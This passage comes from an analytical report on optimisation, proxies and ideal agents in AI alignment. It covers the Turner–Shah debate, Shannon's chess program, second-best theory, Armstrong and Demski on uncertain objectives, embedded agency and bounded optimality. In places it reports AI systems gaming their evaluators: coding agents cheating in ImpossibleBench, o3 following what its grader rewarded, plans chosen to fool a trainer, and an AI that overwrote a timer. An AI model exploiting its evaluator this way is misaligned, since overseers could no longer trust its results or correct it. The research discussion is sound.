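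One commenter feared that an AI that gave up global search would lose to a competitor that kept it. Turner thinks the opposite, because the competitor would have to spend effort both searching for plans that fool its evaluator and defending the evaluator against them.

Shah argues that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because those plans aren't random. If one plan in a trillion is good enough, the agent needs about 40 bits of selection to find one. That selection can come from comparing a trillion plans, or from habits that bring good plans to mind straight away. In the second case, the selection happened during training, and it may have favoured plans that fooled the trainer.

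Suppose one possible plan in a billion fools the evaluator, and the agent always picks such a plan if it considers one. If it considers three random plans per decision, the risk is three in a billion. If it compares a trillion plans, about a thousand of them will fool the evaluator. But suppose the agent considers only three plans, and training has made each one a million times more likely to fool the evaluator. The risk is then about 0.3% per decision and 95% over 1,000 decisions. A narrow search is much safer than a wide one only if the process that generates plans hasn't learned to produce ones that fool the evaluator.

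Shah considers some ways to keep that process safe. An agent could stick to plans similar to ones people have already tried, which he thinks would help for a while, but people will eventually want new plans. It could choose from a safe subset of plans, if anyone can specify one. Or it could select less strongly, though this would make it less capable. The quantilizer takes a similar approach, and it too is only as safe as the behaviour it copies.

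### What trained systems can tell us

Turner is right that a strong search for high ratings can find a learned grader's mistakes. When Gao and colleagues chose the highest-rated of thousands of chatbot answers, the gold reward eventually fell. Other researchers trained an adversary that reliably beat fixed Go programs that play better than any human. Training agents against such attacks didn't solve the problem.

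But Go programs that searched more moves were harder to beat, so search doesn't always magnify an evaluator's errors. A Go program uses the exact rules to work out the positions that follow a move, so searching further ahead can correct a mistaken first evaluation. An agent that plans in the real world has to look ahead with an imperfect model, so more search may correct some errors and exploit others.

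Coding agents provide evidence for Shah's side. They often cheated in *ImpossibleBench*, even though an agent compares only a tiny fraction of the programs it could write, so avoiding a global search doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting its evaluator. Shah also worries that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run to the right.

The kind of agent that training tends to produce also matters. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded, so on that choice it behaved like evaluation-child. This result is compatible with Turner's advice that developers should avoid building such agents, but it counts against any hope that ordinary training will reliably produce value-child. The experiment didn't test whether o3 would look for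 errors in its grader.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, suggests a way to use evaluators without making them targets. It argues that an AI is more likely to exploit a second system that supervises it if that system provides its training signal, or if the AI understands its own situation. The risk is lower if the AI's training goal is largely independent of the supervisor's output, for example when the supervisor is a tool that inspects the AI's internal workings for unwanted goals. This complicates Turner's distinction between training and motivation, because even if a grader is used only in training and never becomes the agent's stated goal, training still favours whatever fools it.

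A direct experiment would give an agent a task and an evaluator with a planted flaw, then vary how many plans the agent compares before acting. If Turner is right, an agent that wants high ratings should exploit the flaw more often as it compares more plans, while one that values the task itself should report the flaw or work around it. Researchers could also keep the number of plans fixed and vary how the agent learned to suggest them. If agents trained with a flawed grader exploit the new flaw even when they consider only two or three plans, then the source of the plans, which is Shah's concern, matters more than how many the agent compares.

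## Is an optimum that nobody can reach still a useful guide to research?

Turner and Shah argued about an agent that rates every possible plan and takes the best one. Nobody can build one, but theorists still reason about ideal agents of this kind, and critics think this misleads them.

A theorist can use an ideal to predict what real systems will approach as they get stronger, to judge a real solution by how far it falls short, or as a design to approximate. An ideal may be bad for one of these purposes and good for another, so an objection to one use need not apply to the others.

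### A chess program for an impossible computer

In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess. It gives a finished game a value of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and works backwards from there by the rule

V(position) = the highest value of −V(next position) over all legal moves.

Here V is the value for the player whose turn it is, and the minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so a computer that checked a million a second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years to choose its first move.

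Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this way of working the "methodology of unbounded analysis". According to *unbounded analysis*, an entry on a forum for AI alignment research, people who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power are confused about what kind of thinking it requires. The entry's example is Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote about a supposed chess-playing machine in the 1830s. If Poe had tried to program one, a faster computer wouldn't have helped him, because nobody had yet thought of searching a tree of moves. Nobody today can write a program that would be a nice AI even on an impossibly large computer, so Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers should work on that problem too.

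Shannon's ideal has been useful in all three ways. Chess programs generally play better when they search further. Computers have worked out the exact value of every position with up to seven pieces, so people can check a player's endgame moves against perfect play. Shannon also proposed an approximation, which looks a few moves ahead and then estimates V by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on. This estimate is a proxy. If the search stops just after a queen has taken a pawn, the program counts a gain of 1, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Because Shannon had already defined V, he could define this error exactly, and he suggested estimating V only in quiet positions to avoid it.

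But the argument doesn't show that researchers have to find the unbounded solution first. Any program that works on a real computer would also work on an infinite one, so a problem with no unbounded solution has no practical solution either. But people can find a working program before they understand it, as when developers trained networks to recognise cats in photographs without writing down a rule for what makes something a cat. The case for finding the unbounded solution first is stronger when nobody can test a program safely, because people need some other reason to trust it.

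### When getting closer makes things worse

Approximating an ideal can make things worse even when the ideal is correct. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of the second best, which shows that if one condition for an optimum cannot be met, it is in general no longer best to meet the others.

Suppose a single factory makes paint. Buyers will pay 10 − q for the last of q tins, each tin costs 2 to make, and the pollution from each tin does 6 worth of damage. The ideal economy meets two conditions. Competition pushes the price down to what a tin costs its producer, and a tax makes the producer pay for the damage. This is the net benefit to society, with the pollution included:

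| | No pollution tax | Tax of 6 per tin |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 0 (4 tins) | 1.5 (1 tin) |
| Competition | −16 (8 tins) | 2 (2 tins) |

Without a tax, replacing the monopoly with competition meets one more condition of the ideal and lowers the benefit from 0 to −16. The monopolist was overcharging, but the high price also limited the pollution.

If the government can introduce a tax but can't break up the monopoly, it should set the tax at 4 rather than at 6, the correct level in the ideal economy. A tax of 4 makes the monopolist produce exactly two tins, which raises the benefit to 2, while a tax of 6 raises it to only 1.5.

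The government finds the tax of 4 by maximising the same benefit, with the monopoly added as a constraint. So the theory is compatible with optimising and with using the ideal to judge results, but it counts against treating every resemblance to the ideal as progress. A developer who makes an agent better at searching, because an ideal agent searches perfectly, may be making the same mistake as a government that breaks up the monopoly before taxing the pollution. The delivery firm at the start of this report made that mistake when it bought a faster computer and kept its old objective.

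### Optimising an open society

The paint example assumed that the government knew every cost and how buyers would behave. Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, argue that people can't know such things about a society. They define optimisation as choosing the object that scores highest on an objective from a set that represents the possible states of a model. Optimisation can go wrong because the model is flawed, because the objective is flawed, or because the act of optimising changes either of them.

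Carissimo and Korecki's argument about models concerns systems that are open, meaning that outside influences keep affecting them, and computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict their behaviour faster than running them step by step. Anyone who optimises such a system has to stop the simulation after some number of steps, N. If an important effect first appears after step N, the chosen option may be best only for the behaviour simulated up to that point. More data may not help either. They cite a proof by Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer that for some classes of functions, no procedure can find a good optimum from samples, however much computing power it has.

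The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley gives the example of a robot that is learning to walk and is scored on the distance it covers. Falling on its face at the first step improves its score, but learning to bend its legs does not, even though it must bend them to walk. Stanley concludes that people with ambitious goals should often follow what seems interesting instead of the objective.

Exams show how optimising can change both the system and the objective. Students respond to a test by cramming or cheating. People may later notice that the scores also reflect which parents could afford a tutor, and change their minds about what the test is worth.

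These are roughly the model gap, the proxy gap and the Lucas critique, but not all of the examples count against the ideal. A robot that covers the greatest possible distance presumably walks well, so the optimum of that objective is fine. The robot in the example fails because it accepts only changes that improve its score immediately, which is an implementation gap. An effect that appears after step N will surprise a cautious planner as well as an optimiser, though it may do less harm to a plan that stays close to what people have tried before.

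Carissimo and Korecki suggest evolution and the economy as inspiration for other methods, because neither has a final goal but both can produce results that people later consider desirable. But calling a result desirable requires a standard for comparing it with others. They make a strong case against carrying out whatever is optimal in a model of society, but their case against using an ideal to explain what went wrong is much weaker.

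### Neth's dilemma

Neth raises a similar objection to decision theory, in which people should maximise a utility function. He asks which function they should use. Nobody can write down a function that is sensitive to everything that matters. A narrower one, such as a function that counts only money, is easy to write down, but it leaves things out, and maximising it will eventually do harm if the balance conditions described earlier hold. Neth compares this to an old problem with formal theories of induction. Their mathematics was sound, but the results depended on which basic concepts people used, and the theories gave no basis for choosing them.

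He concludes that decision procedures based on maximising are "often self-defeating in the long run", and applies this to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar.

This is an objection to maximising as a way of making decisions. The ideal can still serve as a standard, and Neth uses it that way himself when he measures the loss from a proxy against the best possible state. Philosophers often make the same distinction in ethics, where an act may be right because of its consequences even though people who try to calculate consequences choose badly.

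### An optimiser that doubts its objective

There may be a middle way between Neth's two options of using the true objective and using a single proxy. An agent could weigh many possible objectives by how likely each is to be the true one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that an agent with the right uncertainty about its objective can keep maximising and still avoid much of the damage.

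In his example, an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables that all start at zero. Spending x on a variable raises it to √x. The agent knows that people care about five of the variables, and that they also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which ones. If every variable costs the same to raise, three different objectives lead to these results:

| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each other variable | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
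|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 |
| Expected lowest of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agent optimises perfectly in every row. In the first row it ignores 100 things that people care about, and in the others it doesn't, because its designers told it that those things exist. Which of the other rows is better depends on whether more of one thing can make up for less of another. If it can't, the lowest value matters most.

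Armstrong then makes some of the variables take far more resources to raise. An agent that maximises the expected average nearly ignores these. An agent that maximises the expected lowest value also neglects them when there are only a few, accepting the risk that people care about them. With 40 such variables, the chance that people care about at least one is almost 99%, so the agent uses enough resources to raise them all.

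This supports using the ideal for diagnosis. If a perfect optimiser does well with one objective and badly with another, the fault lies in the objective its designers gave it. But Armstrong gave the agent a complete list of the things people might care about, and assumed that more of each is never bad. He admits that it is hard to make such a list, and to handle a variable that people might want to be either high or low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies to anything missing from the list.

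Armstrong also considers an agent that knows almost nothing about its proxy's errors. In *All I know is Goodhart*, it knows only that fully maximising the proxy would be worse than some default policy. Write U for the proxy, V for the true objective and W = V − U for what the proxy misses. If π₀ is the default policy and π* is the policy that maximises the proxy, then V(π₀) > V(π*), and therefore

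W(π₀) − W(π*) > U(π*) − U(π₀).

The right-hand side can't be negative, since π* has the highest proxy score. Without this knowledge, an agent that thinks positive and negative errors are equally likely expects W to be zero everywhere, so it maximises the proxy. With it, the agent expects the proxy to overrate π* and may choose something else.

The agent may not choose anything better, though. Suppose the default scores 0 on the proxy, plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 9.9, and the agent thinks the errors in these scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Once it learns that A is worse than the default, it expects true values of 9.2 for the default, 0.8 for A and 9.9 for B. So it chooses B, which may exploit the same flaw in the proxy as A. A commenter on the post makes this objection, and a reply concedes that a single bit of information can't help much.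 The agent would also need to know that errors in very high scores tend to occur together.

### What the prior has to contain

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong, Abram Demski first worries that an average of many slightly wrong objectives is another slightly wrong objective. An agent that maximises expected value acts on a single function, the average of the possible objectives under its prior. Uncertainty alone doesn't bring that average close enough to the true objective for the 2ε bound to help.

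An agent may ignore the true objective even if its prior includes it. Suppose the agent gives the true objective a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%, and each objective is worth the share of resources that the agent devotes to it. Devoting everything to the wrong objective has an expected value of 0.6, the most of any split, so the true objective gets nothing. Demski roughly estimates that the true objective needs a probability above one half to be sure of any consideration.

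Armstrong replied that this holds only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If each objective is instead worth the square root of its share of the resources, the best split gives about 31% to the true objective, which then reaches 55% of its maximum. Under this assumption, even an objective with a small weight gets something. Demski agreed that another assumption is needed, but wasn't sure that it should be about resources. He suggested that the likely objectives might largely agree, because the agent inferred them all from the same evidence about people.

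His deeper objection concerns realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Bayesian methods usually need this assumption for their strongest guarantees. Without it, an agent may keep overestimating its plans even after many have turned out worse than expected. Demski would also require calibration, meaning that the agent's estimates must not be systematically too high or too low. This helps with ordinary regressional errors, but not with extreme options, because the agent has seen too few of them to learn how wrong its estimates are.

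Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability, meaning that the right answer must be among the hypotheses. He hopes to ensure this by defining what people want as the outcome of a specified procedure. People would then face the difficulty of getting the procedure right.

So the prior has to include the true objective or something very close to it, assign it enough weight given how value grows with resources, and be right about which plans the proxy misjudges together. Demski doubts that any prior people can write down would justify unlimited optimisation. He finds the quantilizer attractive because it can safely optimise harder the more its designers know about the objective.

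### An agent inside its world

Realizability is hard to achieve regardless of human values, because an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and can't hold a complete description of it. Demski and Garrabrant make this argument in *Embedded Agency*, where they list problems the standard ideal agent never faces.

The ideal here is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It interacts with its environment as a person plays a video game, sending actions through the controller and seeing the results on the screen, and nothing in the game can damage the player. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

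A real agent is made of the same material as everything around it. It may have to predict copies of itself, build a cleverer successor, or stop one of its own parts from pursuing a different goal. It may even have trouble comparing two actions. Suppose an agent knows its own program and has to choose between $5 and $10. It looks for a proof of what it would get from each choice. If it proves that it will take the $5, then the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because the first half is false. The agent then takes the $5, which makes the proof correct. Agents of some designs can find such a proof, and more computing power doesn't prevent it.

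This makes ideals less useful for prediction. Making a system stronger may bring its choices closer to AIXI's, but unlike AIXI, it will still be part of the world it acts on. The difference hardly matters for a chess program, since nothing on the board can change the rules or the result table. It matters more for the AI mentioned earlier that had to speed up a function and overwrote the timer instead.

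But Demski and Garrabrant found these problems by asking what happens when each of AIXI's assumptions fails. AIXI was a better starting point for this than a vague description of real agents would have been, because it is precise and wrong in known ways.

### The best program for a given machine

If the trouble with ideals is that nobody can reach them, it seems sensible to choose one that somebody can. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality. Instead of asking for the best action in each situation, they ask for the best program that a particular machine can run. Write L for the set of programs that will run on machine M, and E for the environment. The program to look for is the l in L with the highest

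Value(l, M, E),

which is the average score that the machine earns in the environment when it runs l. The machine's speed and memory are part of the problem, and a program that thinks for too long gets the score of an agent that acted too late.

Russell and Subramanian used the example of a mail-sorting machine. Suppose 60 letters go past each minute, and the machine can read addresses in two ways:

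| | Quick reading | Thorough reading |
|---|---|---|
| Time per letter | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Accuracy | 80% | 99% |
| Letters sorted correctly per minute | 48 | 20 |
| The same, on a machine three times as fast | 48 | 59 |

The slower machine should use quick reading and the faster one thorough reading. A perfect reasoner would take no time over any letter, so the ideal doesn't help us choose between them. Bounded optimality also avoids part of the second-best problem because it includes the machine's limits from the start. Quick reading need not be a cut-down version of thorough reading.

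The optimum is now reachable in the sense that some program on the machine achieves it, but the designer still has to find that program. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, so the designer faces the sort of search that the agent no longer has to do. Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some fixed k, the program does as well on sufficiently hard problems with a machine k times faster as the best program does on the original machine. This is easier to prove, but a program that needs a machine a million times faster also meets the standard.

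Bounded optimality closes the gap between the ideal and the hardware, but leaves the proxy gap and the model gap as they were. If the score counts correctly sorted letters and ignores torn ones, the best program may tear a lot of letters, and a better search for programs will make this more likely. The designer also needs an accurate description of E, which Carissimo and Korecki think nobody can have for a society. Bounded optimality only partly answers Demski and Garrabrant's objection. Its definition takes account of the time the agent spends thinking, but keeps the machine separate from its environment, so nothing in E can alter the program.

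Russell later argued that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. This addresses the gap between the proxy and what people want, but like Armstrong's proposal, it needs a suitable prior.

### Theory without experiments

Critics also object that people who study ideals rarely check them against anything. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, defended this practice in 2025. In *Agent foundations*, he describes his field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. The field tries to understand something real, but he spends his time reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and he has never felt the need to run an experiment.

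One of Altair's reasons is that powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to see what it does would be far too dangerous. Another is that he doesn't think researchers lack data. A chemist in ancient Greece couldn't have worked out the structure of matter by thought alone, because everyday observations fit too many theories. Altair thinks agents are more like computation. Once people had the idea of a computing machine, they could have developed much of the theory without transistors. He believes scientists in Charles Babbage's time could have done it.

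In the longest reply, an anonymous commenter argues that researchers find out by experiment whether a piece of mathematics describes anything. People remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the many more that didn't. Computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat definition, and nobody knows yet whether agency is another. The commenter adds that researchers can already study people and current AI systems. If a theory doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to trust it about the first dangerous system, which may be just as messy.

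Another commenter answered that thought experiments and mathematics produced many of the basic ideas in science, from Galileo's relativity to information theory, and that most experiments also produce nothing useful. The critic replied that those ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test them. Altair had given the example of Alan Turing, who he said developed his theory to build better computers, but readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics. Altair said he wasn't very confident of the history. If the readers are right, Turing's theory turned out to be useful even though he didn't design it to be, which fits the critic's point about selective memory.

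Altair also qualified his position in the comments. By "experiments" he didn't mean all contact with reality, and he does worry about whether his assumptions are realistic. After more than three years he has no theory that makes strong claims, so he has nothing to test yet, and he expects he may need a few more years. This is a fair answer, but until he has such a theory, outsiders can't tell slow progress from failure.

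Some ideals already make predictions that can be tested. AIXI predicts what comes next using Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. Cole Wyeth, another commenter, says he used it to predict that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, on sequences drawn from the distribution it assumes. He reports that they apparently do, though he calls the connection very loose. The o3 experiments described earlier also tested a claim about agents, that reinforcement learning makes them follow their grader, and did not require a superintelligence.

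At the end of his essay, Altair points out that nuclear physicists got reactions mostly right at the first attempt. But before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in 1942, it had built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a chain reaction. The team measured how neutrons multiplied in each pile and used theory to calculate how large a pile would have to be to sustain one.
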